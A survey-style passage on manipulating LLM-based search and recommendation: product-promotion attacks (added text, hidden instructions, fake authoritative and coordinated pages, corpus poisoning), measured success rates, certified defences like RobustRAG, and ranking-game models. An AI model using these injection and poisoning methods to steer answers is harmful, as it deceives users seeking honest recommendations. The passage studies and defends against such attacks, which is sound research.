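Suppose the first sentence of a two-sentence answer has 10 words and cites the MacBook's page, and the second has 30 words and cites the Dell's. If we leave out the division by 40 words, which affects both equally, the MacBook's page scores 10 × e^(−1/2) = 6.07 and the Dell's scores 30 × e^(−1) = 11.04, or 35% and 65% of the total. The Dell wins by this measure, even though the MacBook is mentioned first. However long the answer, a word in the first sentence counts for at most e (about 2.7) times as much as a word in the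 last, so a longer sentence can easily outweigh an earlier one.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose this decay because clicks on classical search results fall steeply with rank. That is a weak reason to use it for conversational answers, since hardly anyone clicks their links. The measure also gives no credit to a product that the answer names without citing its page, and it gives full credit to a sentence that cites the page for the Dell laptop to warn people against buying it. Order of mention also fails to distinguish warnings from recommendations.

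They therefore added a "subjective impression" score, for which GPT-3.5 rates seven aspects of each citation, including its relevance, its influence on the answer and how likely the user is to click it. Because the ratings were poorly calibrated, they rescaled the scores to match the mean and variance of the first measure.

In the main experiment of "GEO: Generative Engine Optimization", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question from the top five Google results, one of which had been picked at random and edited. Unedited sources had an average visibility of 19.3%, close to the 20% that five equal sources would each get. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%.

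*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) still uses the same measure of length and position, and reports the usefulness of the answer separately. Both measures are needed because an edit can increase a page's share of the answer while making the answer worse.

### The experiments of 2024

Pfrommer and colleagues collected 1,147 product pages from manufacturers' websites, in 50 categories from lipstick to lawn mowers. For the experiments they kept eight brands per category and one page per brand. They used a model to extract the text about the product and truncated it to 1,000 characters, so an added paragraph could make up a large part of the recommending model's input.

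The model was prompted to include all eight products, so the results contained almost no omissions, even though commercial engines normally omit a retrieved page.

They first measured how much the brand name, the page text and the input position each affected the scores of unedited pages. For each factor they computed an F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. A value of 1 means the factor makes no real difference. The brand name strongly affected the scores from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, while the page text had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's scores. For Mixtral 8x22, an open model from the French company Mistral, the median F-statistic for input position was about 127, far higher than for the other two factors. All the models tended to favour products that came earlier in the input.

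The researchers then tried to promote the product with the lowest average score in each category. A second language model proposed text to add to the page. The search scored each proposal using the recommending model's answers, then kept the best ones and revised them.

| Model | Average gain in score | Share of the distance to the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
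| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
| Sonar Large Online (Perplexity) | 2.89 | 54.2% |

The last column divides the product's gain in average score by the largest gain it could have made. A product that rises from 2 to 7, when the maximum is 8, has gained five of a possible six points, or 83%.

The result for Sonar is the smallest but perhaps the most worrying, because the text worked on a commercial system whose processing Pfrommer and colleagues couldn't see. They reused the text they had found for GPT-4 Turbo instead of running the search against Sonar, then put the pages on a web server. They gave Sonar the addresses, so the test didn't depend on the pages being retrieved.

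GPT-4 Turbo made little use of ordinary page text, yet the added text still influenced it. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to any text that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears. They also speculate that stronger models, which read their sources more closely, might be even easier to manipulate.

They scored each proposal on only two answers to save money. A company with one page to promote could afford a much longer search. On the other hand, they tested no defences, and on every model except Sonar they promoted the product with the most room to rise.

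### What newer measurements show

*GEO-Bench* reruns this type of search on the same product data and on four other datasets, with each product as the target in turn. It reports a normalised rank gain, which is the number of places gained divided by the maximum possible for a list of that length. The average was 0.179, and 24% of targets moved up to first place.

The two scales differ, which makes this attack look much weaker than the one in 2024. A product that starts second can gain only one place, however good the attack. If starting positions are spread evenly, an attack that always reached first place would average 0.5. On the data of Pfrommer and colleagues, the search scored 0.32, roughly two thirds of that maximum, which falls within their original range. It did much worse elsewhere. On one set of 30 products, none of the methods in *GEO-Bench* scored above 0.07, and on GPT-4o-mini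 none averaged above 0.099. The original result seems real but partly specific to its dataset.

Comparisons between papers are risky. *GEO-Bench* scored the texts produced by another attack, StealthRank, twice. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 with the common protocol. Among other differences, the script wrapped the prompt in a format meant for an older model, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

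Subject to that caution, attacks on the commercial models of 2025 worked very well. Jin and colleagues took lists of ten products from Amazon's search and tried to promote the last product in each. With the most effective kind of added text for each model, that product reached first place in 80.3% of cases, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without any edit, it never reached first place, because the models largely kept the order in which they received the products. The added text therefore had to overcome a default order more than a considered judgement about which product was better.

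Caville and colleagues tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with four questions about restaurants, hotels and tours. Each trial allowed up to 20 rounds of edits to one page and counted as a success if the target came first in any round. The attack succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, but only 12 of those successes came in the first round. With unedited pages, the target came first in none of 160 answers.

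A best-of-20 measure gives a higher figure than an expected score, since one lucky answer is enough. Caville and colleagues therefore replayed each winning edit ten times in fresh sessions, and the target came first in 80.5% of the replays. If failed trials count as zero, an attacker who ran this search would come first in about 40% of later answers on average, with 59% for Haiku and 22% for Sonnet. The 40% figure is slightly high, because half of the questions were tested only with techniques that had already done well on the others. The trials also cover only eight combinations of question and model, whose success rates ranged from 26% to 100%.

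The kind of text that works for attackers seems to have changed. Caville and colleagues found that claims presented as ordinary content generally beat instructions to the model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reports a similar result from tests on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. Hidden instructions got the attacker's product recommended in 0.3% of cases on average. A single page that falsely appeared to come from an authoritative institution succeeded in 14.2%, and several apparently independent pages that agreed succeeded in 24.8%. The hidden instructions were written in advance and not refined against each model, so 0.3% may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. However, Caville and colleagues did refine their instructions, and these still generally did worse than ordinary-looking claims.

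Success rates now vary widely between models. In the same tests, the overall rate ranged from 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply when the attacker's pages have already reached the search results, and any recommendation counts as a success, even if it doesn't come first.

The evidence on whether stronger models are easier to manipulate is mixed. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions into passages that models had to rank, and found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. They tested several sizes of the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, among others. The exception was Flan-T5, an older model that was highly resistant. It has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network processes the whole input before another part writes the output.

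*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* shows the opposite pattern among mostly commercial models. Attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.5% of cases and against the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.4-nano was more vulnerable than GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek's Flash model more than its Pro model. The two papers tested different attacks, one using instructions and the other mostly false evidence. Greater size plausibly makes a model better at following an inserted instruction, unless its developer has trained it not to, and also better at noticing a doubtful source, but neither paper tests this explanation. The speculation of 2024 doesn't hold as a general rule.

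### Rivals, the ranker and the long run

In this formulation, the attacker edits one page while everything else stays fixed. Real attackers can publish several pages, which seems to help them a lot. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one supporting source to 55% with two and 77% with three, while repeating a single source made almost no difference.

Rival owners can also edit their pages. In the experiments of Pfrommer and colleagues, when all eight products appear in an answer, they receive the scores 1 to 8, so their average score would still be 4.5 if all eight owners ran the same search. The table shows what one owner gains while the other seven do nothing. These gains measure the incentive to attack, but they can't predict the outcome once the others respond.

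The ranker doesn't respond either. Aggarwal and colleagues give the engine a goal, which is to make the most relevant sources the most visible, but they leave the goal's exact form open and never let the engine adapt. *GEO-Bench* simulates one simple response, in which the engine restores the original text of any page that a language-model judge flags. With the judge set to flag 6% of untouched pages, this cut the average gain of the search from 0.179 to 0.074. When a different model wrote the attacks, the gain fell only from 0.177 to 0.136. None of these attacks was designed to evade the judge, and an attacker who knew about the judge could add "the judge doesn't flag the text" to the conditions that define A.

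The objective also covers a single question at a single time and has no penalty for editing, unlike the game of Madmon and colleagues. Huang and colleagues consider another drawback, that buyers who recognise manipulation become more sceptical of the brand.

An engine may also drop the site. Suppose an edit raises a shop's monthly income from conversational search from 100 to 150, and after a year the engine finds the edit and excludes the shop for good. The shop has gained 600 but now loses 100 a month, so after six months the gain is gone, and from then on the shop is worse off than if it had never made the edit. An owner who expects to close within the year would still make the edit.

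## Guarantees against a fixed number of corrupted sources

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Some researchers therefore design defences that provably keep the answer correct whatever an attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of the retrieved passages.

These defences mainly respond to corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading documents to the collection a system searches so that the system gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers usually test them against PoisonedRAG, an attack that generates texts for one question. The search step tends to retrieve these texts, which lead the model to a particular wrong answer, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain.

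### The defender's worst case

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, state the defender's aim formally. A search returns k passages for a question. The attacker can insert up to k′ passages with any text, in any position, and knows the question, the model and the defence in full. A function M scores the response r against a reference answer a. The defence is τ-robust on this question if

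M(r, a) ≥ τ for every response r that such an attacker could cause.

For a factual question, M is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Certifying a question means proving that M stays at 1 under every permitted attack. Certified accuracy is the share of questions with such a proof.

A site owner who wants an early mention differs from the worst-case attacker, who wants only to make the answer bad and disregards expense and effort. The owner cares about one product and may give up if the edit is too expensive or difficult. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that training a classifier against purely hostile opponents makes it needlessly conservative. They instead train it against every opponent whose goals fall within a set the designer considers plausible. If the set contains all possible goals, their method becomes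 ordinary worst-case training. In their experiments, even a little knowledge of the opponent's goals could help.

A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on guessing those goals correctly, but it assumes a fixed number of corrupted pages, k′. When owners decide whether an attack is worthwhile, that number depends on how much an early mention is worth to them, and a guarantee for k′ = 1 doesn't help predict whether one owner will attack or six.

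### How RobustRAG certifies an answer

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, divides the passages into groups, by default one passage per group, and runs the model on the same question separately for each group. A corrupted passage can then spoil only its own group's answer. If a passage doesn't help, the model can output "I don't know", and the system leaves that reply out.

The system then combines the separate answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which company makes a certain tablet, and the search returns ten honest passages. Eight lead the model to answer Samsung, and the second and fifth lead it to answer Huawei.

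An attacker who inserts k′ passages pushes the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top ten. The certificate counts the votes of the remaining honest passages and holds if the winner leads the runner-up by more than k′.

| Corrupted passages | Honest votes left (Samsung–Huawei) | Lead | Result if the attacker backs Huawei | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–2 | 5 | 7–3 | Holds |
| 2 | 6–2 | 4 | 6–4 | Holds |
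| 3 | 5–2 | 3 | 5–5 | Fails |
| 4 | 4–2 | 2 | 4–6 | Fails |

Each corrupted passage cuts Samsung's lead by two, because it replaces a vote for Samsung with one for Huawei. With three, the attacker can force a tie, so the answer depends on how the system breaks ties. With four, Huawei wins. Even if all ten honest passages had supported Samsung, five corrupted ones could have forced a tie.

A site owner who edits a page that already ranks changes a passage somewhere in the list instead of pushing out the last one. Xiang and colleagues cover this case by checking every choice of k′ passages. The extra check doesn't change the result in the tablet example, since the worst choice is again to replace passages that support Samsung.

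Voting is harder when the model answers in free text, because "Samsung" and "Samsung makes it" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing any passage. With ten answers and the default settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. If one passage is corrupted, the attacker can't remove a keyword that appears in two or more of the other answers, or add one that appears in none of them. The attacker therefore controls only whether keywords that appear in exactly one of the other answers are kept. To certify the question, the researchers run the model on every combination of keywords that the attacker could produce and take the worst result. If there are too many combinations to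 check, they count the question as uncertified.

Another version combines the passages while the model is writing. For each possible next word, the system adds up the probabilities the model gives that word when reading each passage separately. No passage can add more than 1 to a word's total, so k′ corrupted passages can change the gap between two words' totals by at most k′. When the gap is too small to be safe, the system can use the word the model would choose without any passages.

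### Certified accuracy and its cost

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question, at most one of them corrupted. With two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions. On short-answer questions, it was 31% to 38% for recent news (RealtimeQA) and 26% to 36% for questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions). Each figure comes from 100 questions. Certified accuracy falls as the number of corrupted results allowed rises, and reaches zero when half of the results can be corrupted.

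The system did much better against actual attacks than its certificate guarantees. On the news questions, Mistral with the keyword version answered 72% correctly under prompt injection, compared with 5% without a defence. Its certified accuracy was 38%. It also answered the other 34% correctly under this attack, but those answers could not be proved safe. A better attack might succeed on some of these questions, and others may be safe even though the proof is too coarse to show it.

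Without any attack, the defence reduced accuracy on short questions little or not at all. Mistral answered 69% of the news questions correctly with no defence, 71% with the keyword version and 62% with the version that combines probabilities. The drop was larger for longer answers. On short biographies, which a language model graded out of 100, Mistral's score fell from 78.4 without the defence to between 63.4 and 71.2 with it.

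*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) later reported larger losses for the keyword version, using GPT-4o-mini. Its score fell by six points on each of the same two sets of short questions, and from 81 to 61.2 on biographies. Shen, Imana and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and they used a language model to judge the short answers, whereas Xiang and colleagues had searched the text for the reference answer, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the loss on biographies is large in both tests, and this matters because commercial engines mostly write answers of several paragraphs.

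Larger groups recover some accuracy, because the model can use several passages together. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss on the news questions. But ten passages make only four such groups, so two corrupted passages in different groups corrupt half of them, and the vote can no longer be certified. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system.

### Newer defences

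In most language models, the representation of each word depends on the words before it, through a mechanism called attention. A corrupted document can therefore change how the model represents an honest document that comes later in the same input. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, keep all the documents in one input but block attention between them. The question and the answer can still draw on every document, and the defence requires no retraining.

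On Natural Questions, with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 41% to 17% when one of five documents was poisoned. Accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, so many answers were still wrong even when the attack failed. The defence was weaker when two of the five documents were poisoned, reducing the success rate from 52% to 39%. In that case, RAGDefender, an existing filter that looks for similarities between documents, reduced it to 19%, and the two defences together reduced it to 16%.

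Sparse attention has no certificate. The words of the answer still depend on every document, so a persuasive false claim can directly affect them. Poisoned documents succeeded 23% of the time when they resembled the honest ones, compared with 15% when they resembled them least. This probably favours a seller whose page looks like any other review.

With no attack, blocking attention cut the Llama model's accuracy from 78% to 71% on questions that need facts from several documents. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it to 92%. Dekel and colleagues report no such training for the standard version, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar questions. They tested only open models because the method needs access to the attention mechanism, but a company running a search engine on its own model has that access.

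*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee from RobustRAG's. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three and computes an embedding for each group. For each group, it finds the smallest angle around the embedding that takes in more than half of all the groups, and it picks the group with the smallest such angle as the most central. It then averages the embeddings of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the model.

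The guarantee requires that most groups contain no poisoned passage. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee no longer applies. If all eight passages agreed before any were poisoned, a simple vote among them would withstand three poisoned passages.

Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poisoning can rotate the combined embedding, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The limit is also loose. On Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, it averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral 7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) for Vicuna 7B. Two embeddings at 90 degrees have a similarity of zero, so a limit of 100 degrees excludes very little. Tan and colleagues write that their method doesn't assume a strict separation between clean and poisoned passages, yet in their appendix they assume one to show that the chosen group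 is clean.

The measured results are better than the guarantee. With one passage in eight poisoned, PRA-RAG cut the attack's success rate on Mistral from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy from 26% to 62%. In the same test, the attack succeeded more often against RobustRAG, at 9%, but RobustRAG was also more accurate, at 66%. PRA-RAG took 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues designed the method to resist false content, not prompt injection.

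In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that their filter leaves only honest documents, provided that three conditions hold. Fewer than half of the documents may be poisoned, honest documents must have similar effects on a model's internal state, and every poisoned document must differ from every honest one by a minimum amount. They acknowledge that some false documents won't meet the last condition.

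### Applying the guarantees to product recommendations

Xiang and colleagues consider a small k′ realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. The test in which nine conversational engines blocked almost all classical spam supports this. However, the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped publishes many articles for a single client, who could plausibly get several passages into the same answer. A guarantee also requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones, so a single malicious passage can rule it out on an obscure subject, like that of Germain's hot dog page.

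Shen and colleagues do consider commercial attackers, such as a company that wants its own product in an AI Overview. Their defence, ReliabilityRAG, also gets a separate answer from each passage. A second model marks contradictory pairs of answers, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and the second model makes few enough errors, the probability of keeping a malicious passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. Xiang and colleagues refused to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it, but Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making that difficult.

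The tests covered factual questions and biographies, and the approach probably wouldn't work for recommendations. Suppose a user asks for the best tablet and the engine retrieves eight pages, each from a different manufacturer, as in the data of Pfrommer and colleagues. Each page on its own would probably lead the model to recommend that manufacturer's tablet. Every tablet would then get one vote, so RobustRAG would have no winner to certify, even without an attacker. In ReliabilityRAG, all eight answers would contradict each other, so the largest consistent set would be a single page, and the tie-breaking rule would give the recommendation to the manufacturer whose page ranked highest in retrieval.

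If the answers only call each tablet a good choice, they don't contradict each other, and the system keeps all eight pages, including any manipulated one. ReliabilityRAG needs honest answers to agree with each other and malicious answers to contradict them. This condition is reasonable for a question like the height of a mountain, but hard to satisfy when sellers describe their own products.

Independent reviews would help, but honest reviewers disagree, which reduces the margin that the certificate needs. If ten honest reviews split 5–3–2, one corrupted passage could replace a vote for the leader with one for the runner-up, leaving them tied 4–4.

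The guarantees also don't cover the order in which products are mentioned. Xiang and colleagues count a short answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so an attacker's tablet could come first and the reference second without affecting the score. Their keyword version sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically before the model writes its final answer, so the model has no information about which product the passages favoured.

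A defender could certify stability instead of correctness, by proving that the corrupted passages can't change the answer the engine would give without them. This works for a vote, and PRA-RAG's limit on the embedding is a loose form of it. But the remaining pages may also belong to sellers, so the protected answer could favour whoever already dominates the results. The original guarantees are better suited to factual questions about a purchase, such as whether a tablet has a headphone jack, because these have a right answer that independent reviewers can check.

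Assuming the worst case can also be too pessimistic when there are many sellers. Suppose five of ten passages are unmanipulated and support Samsung's tablet, while five rival makers have each manipulated one of the others. If each rival promotes its own brand, Samsung gets five votes and each rival gets one. RobustRAG still can't certify the result, because the five corrupted passages could all have promoted the same brand, which competing sellers would rarely have a reason to do.

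## Site owners competing for one ranked list

Researchers first modelled competition between site owners for ordinary ranked lists, and later models of citations in generated answers reuse most of the components of those earlier models.

### The probability ranking principle

Most ranking methods order documents by their estimated probability of being relevant, following the probability ranking principle that Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. If three pages have a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of answering a question, a user who reads only the top result is most likely to find the answer when the 90% page comes first. The argument for the principle assumes that users benefit only from relevance, that they all benefit in the same way, and that the relevance of one document doesn't depend on the others.

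Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015), in *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings*, pointed out that the principle also assumes the documents stay the same. Owners rewrite their pages in response to rankings, so the best order for current users may leave later users with worse pages. The longer version, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017), keeps Robertson's other assumptions, so any loss must come from the owners' responses.

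In the games that Ben Basat and colleagues study, each site owner chooses what to write about, and users read only the first result. An owner's payoff is the benefit that users get from the owner's page, so the sum of the payoffs is the total benefit to users. The researchers use the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best total that the sites could achieve to the total in the worst equilibrium.

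Suppose two-thirds of queries are about tablets and one-third about e-readers, and each of two sites can write about one topic. If both write about tablets, each ranks first for half of the tablet queries, or 1/3 of all queries. A site that switched to e-readers would also get 1/3, so neither gains by switching, and people who ask about e-readers find nothing. Together the sites serve 2/3 of queries when they could serve all of them, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. No ranking rule can prevent this outcome, because a site that switches to e-readers can never get more than the 1/3 of queries about them. In this simple game, the probability ranking principle does as well as any other rule.

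That changes if a site can cover both topics on one page. Readers have to look for the part they want, so suppose the combined page is worth 0.8 to them instead of 1. Under the principle, a page only about tablets always beats the combined page on tablet queries. Ben Basat and colleagues propose a rule that puts the combined page first on those queries with probability 1 − 3c/(2(1 + c)), where c is that page's value. With c = 0.8, the probability is one in three.

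| What the two sites publish | Payoffs under the principle | Payoffs under the randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both cover only tablets | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| One covers only tablets, the other covers both topics | 0.67, 0.27 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| Both cover both topics | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Under the principle, adding e-readers to a tablet page lowers a site's payoff from 0.33 to 0.27, so the site leaves the page alone. Under the randomised rule, adding them raises its payoff to 0.44, and the other site does best by staying with tablets. Some people who ask about tablets now get the less convenient page, which lowers their average benefit from 1 to 0.93. People who ask about e-readers get 0.8 instead of nothing, and the overall benefit rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

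When exactly two-thirds of queries are about tablets, the principle also permits a better equilibrium, in which the sites split the topics. That equilibrium disappears when the share is slightly larger, but the randomised rule keeps its advantage until the share reaches 89%. The rule depends on combined pages being reasonably useful. If c is at most 1/3, then for some queries no ranking rule can bring the price of anarchy below 1.5.

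Ben Basat and colleagues find a similar effect when each site covers one topic but writes about some topics better than others. Suppose tablets and laptops are equally popular topics. Site A's page would be worth 1 to readers if it covered tablets and 0.9 if it covered laptops, while Site B's would be worth 0.8 and 0.1. Under the principle, A would outrank B on either topic, so A covers tablets and B is left with laptops, for a total value of 1.1. If they swapped topics, the total would be 1.7.

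An alternative rule tosses a coin between two pages on the same topic when the worse one has at least about 68% of the quality of the better one. B can then expect at least 0.4 from tablets, so it stays there. A would get only 0.5 from sharing the topic, so it moves to laptops for 0.9. The sites end up with the better arrangement, and no coin is tossed because they cover different topics. For two sites, the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2 under the principle, but is at most 1.683 under the coin-toss rule.

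These results show that the principle can be suboptimal, but not that randomising always helps. They also depend on owners gaining exactly what readers gain. A tablet maker profits from ranking first whether or not its page is good, so modelling it requires separate payoffs for owners and readers.

### Outbidding and dropping back

The publishers' game of Madmon and colleagues separates the two. Each page is a point in a space of embeddings, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. The query is another point, x\*, and each owner i has an original page, x₀ⁱ, that they would prefer to publish. If owner i publishes xᵢ, their payoff is

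uᵢ = rᵢ − λ · d(xᵢ, x₀ⁱ)

where rᵢ is the probability that the page comes first, d is a distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the cost factor, which sets how much the owner minds departing from the original. The benefit to a user is 1 minus the distance between the query and whichever page comes first. Under the probability ranking principle, the page closest to the query always comes first, and pages at equal distances have equal chances.

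The simplest case has two sites on a line. Both original pages are at 0, the query is at 1, distance is squared, and λ is 0.6, so a site at position x has a penalty of 0.6x². The sites take turns and move in steps of 0.1.

| Move | A's position | B's position | A's payoff | B's payoff | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start with their original pages | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A edges ahead | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.19 |
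| B overtakes | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| After seven more overtaking moves | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.51 | −0.38 | 0.99 |
| B reaches the query | 0.9 | 1 | −0.49 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A restores its original page | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B drops back | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

When B reaches the query, A can't outrank it. Tying with B would give A a payoff of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so A gives up and restores its original page. B then has no reason to stay so far from its own original page, so it moves back until it is just ahead of A. A then outranks B again, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

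Smaller steps wouldn't end the cycle, because no pair of positions is a pure equilibrium. If the sites are tied short of the query, either one gains by moving slightly closer. If they are tied at the query, either gains by returning home. If one is ahead, it can move back slightly and still rank first at a lower cost. With a cost factor λ of 0.4, however, both sites would stay at the query, where each would get 0.1 and couldn't do better by leaving. In this example, the cycle appears once λ exceeds one half.

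Madmon and colleagues simulated the game with two publishers in a two-dimensional space, drawing the query and the original pages at random. Most runs under the principle never settled. Nearly all that did settle stopped at the start, because the site further from the query couldn't overtake the other in a single permitted step. In the rest, the sites overtook each other and then retreated, like the two sites above. Users briefly got almost perfectly relevant pages, then lost them when both sites withdrew.

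### Smoother ranking rules

The principle causes this instability because a tiny edit can move a site's chance of coming first from 0 to 1. Madmon and colleagues therefore looked for ranking rules under which the chance changes gradually, particularly ones that create a potential game.

In a potential game, a single function φ, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Every improving move therefore raises φ. Since φ has a maximum, players who move only when they gain more than some small amount must eventually stop. The game in the table above can't have a potential, because a sequence of improving moves leads back to an earlier position, where φ would have to be higher than it was the first time.

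Their linear rule does give a potential game. For two sites, the chance that site i comes first is

rᵢ = 1/2 + a · (rival's distance from the query − own distance from the query)

with a slope a of at most 1/2. The rival's distance is simply added on, so it affects how much a site earns but not which page is best for it. With a = 1/2, each site in the example maximises −½(1 − x)² − 0.6x², and the answer is x = 0.45 whatever the other site does. Adding up this expression for both sites gives the potential. More generally, with n sites, squared distance and the steepest slope allowed, each owner's best page is a weighted average of the query and the original:

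xᵢ = (x\* + λn · x₀ⁱ) / (1 + λn)

The softmax rule makes each site's chance of coming first proportional to e^(−β · distance from the query). A high β makes the rule resemble the probability ranking principle, while a low β gives every site a similar chance. The next table applies these rules to the two sites in the example.

| Ranking rule | Where both sites settle | Benefit to user | Sum of the sites' payoffs |
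|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ranking principle | Nowhere | 0.74 (average) | 0.58 (average) |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Linear, a = 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The averages for the principle are based on steps of 0.1 and equal weight for each stage of the cycle. With very small steps, the average benefit to users falls to about 0.67, slightly below the linear rule's average.

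Gentle rules leave users much worse off, because a site that gains little from being more relevant stays close to its original page. Steeper rules can serve users better than the principle does, but they leave site owners worse off. Madmon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The linear rule and softmax with β of 1, 5 or 10 always settled, but users did better than under the principle only when β was 5 or 10, and did worse under the other two rules.

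The rule can be too steep. At β = 30, the two sites in the example would meet at 0.93, where each would have a payoff just below zero and would do better to restore its original page. Softmax also does not guarantee in general that a series of improving edits will end. Madmon and colleagues prove that the only rule of this proportional type that gives a potential game is one that ignores the pages, and they construct a softmax game in which four small improving edits lead back to the start.

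The linear rule has the guarantee but becomes very weak when many sites compete, because its slope can't exceed 1/n, where n is the number of sites. With ten sites, a perfectly relevant page comes first only 20% of the time, even if the other nine are as far from the query as possible. Madmon and colleagues defend the rule for niche subjects with a few major publishers.

Under the linear rule, the owners' combined payoff falls as the editing cost λ rises to 1/n, then increases again because high values of λ eventually discourage everyone from competing. Users generally do worse as λ rises, even beyond 1/n, because pages stay further from what they asked for.

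The model also equates closeness to the query with usefulness, so an owner who edits towards x\* always helps users, and only moving away harms them. This assumption fits edits that make a page clearer or more complete, but not keyword stuffing or an invented battery life, which raise a page's estimated relevance without making it more useful. A rule that gave the most benefit in these simulations could be the one that most rewards keyword stuffing and false claims.

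### Why the same principle can also be stable

Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, prove that better-response dynamics always reach a pure equilibrium under the probability ranking principle, and they present this as a strong justification for the principle. Both results are correct, but they concern different games.

In their model, each author picks one topic from a finite list and can switch topics freely. The quality of each author's page on each topic is fixed. An author's payoff is the share of queries about the chosen topic multiplied by the chance of ranking first. Suppose 50% of queries are about tablets, 30% about laptops and 20% about e-readers, and two authors write equally well about laptops. If both start with laptops, each gets 0.15. One of them, who is far better on tablets, switches to tablets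 and gets 0.5. The other is now alone on laptops and gets 0.3, more than the 0.2 available from e-readers, so neither author switches again.

Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the authors' moves could form a cycle and derive a contradiction. An author with the sole best page on the most popular topic already gets the highest payoff any topic can offer, so that author never leaves, and the best quality available on the topic never falls. The researchers extend this argument to the other topics in order of popularity. In a cycle, each topic's best quality must return to its starting value, so if it never falls, it can't rise either. Only the number of equally good authors sharing each topic can then change, and the researchers show that such moves can't form a cycle.

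The difference depends on whether owners can choose how relevant to make their pages and whether greater relevance takes more effort. The finite list of topics doesn't explain it on its own, because the two tablet review sites in the earlier example had only three options each and still cycled. When quality is fixed and editing takes no effort, an author who has fallen behind on a topic can't overtake the leader, and the leader saves no effort by making the page worse.

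In this setting, smooth ranking rules can be unstable where the probability ranking principle is stable. A weak page on a topic has no effect on the authors ranked ahead of it under the principle, but under softmax it takes some of their readers, so a weak author who joins the topic can drive a better one away. Ben-Porat and colleagues construct a game with four authors and three topics that cycles under softmax and similar rules.

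Their model is closer to a magazine deciding which products to review, while the publishers' game is closer to a shop tuning one page for one query, as most GEO methods do. An equilibrium also isn't necessarily good for users. The sites with unequal writing skills fit this model when payoffs include quality, a case the proof also covers. Under the principle, they would reliably settle on the arrangement worth 1.1 to users instead of the one worth 1.7.

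### Owners who learn from past rankings

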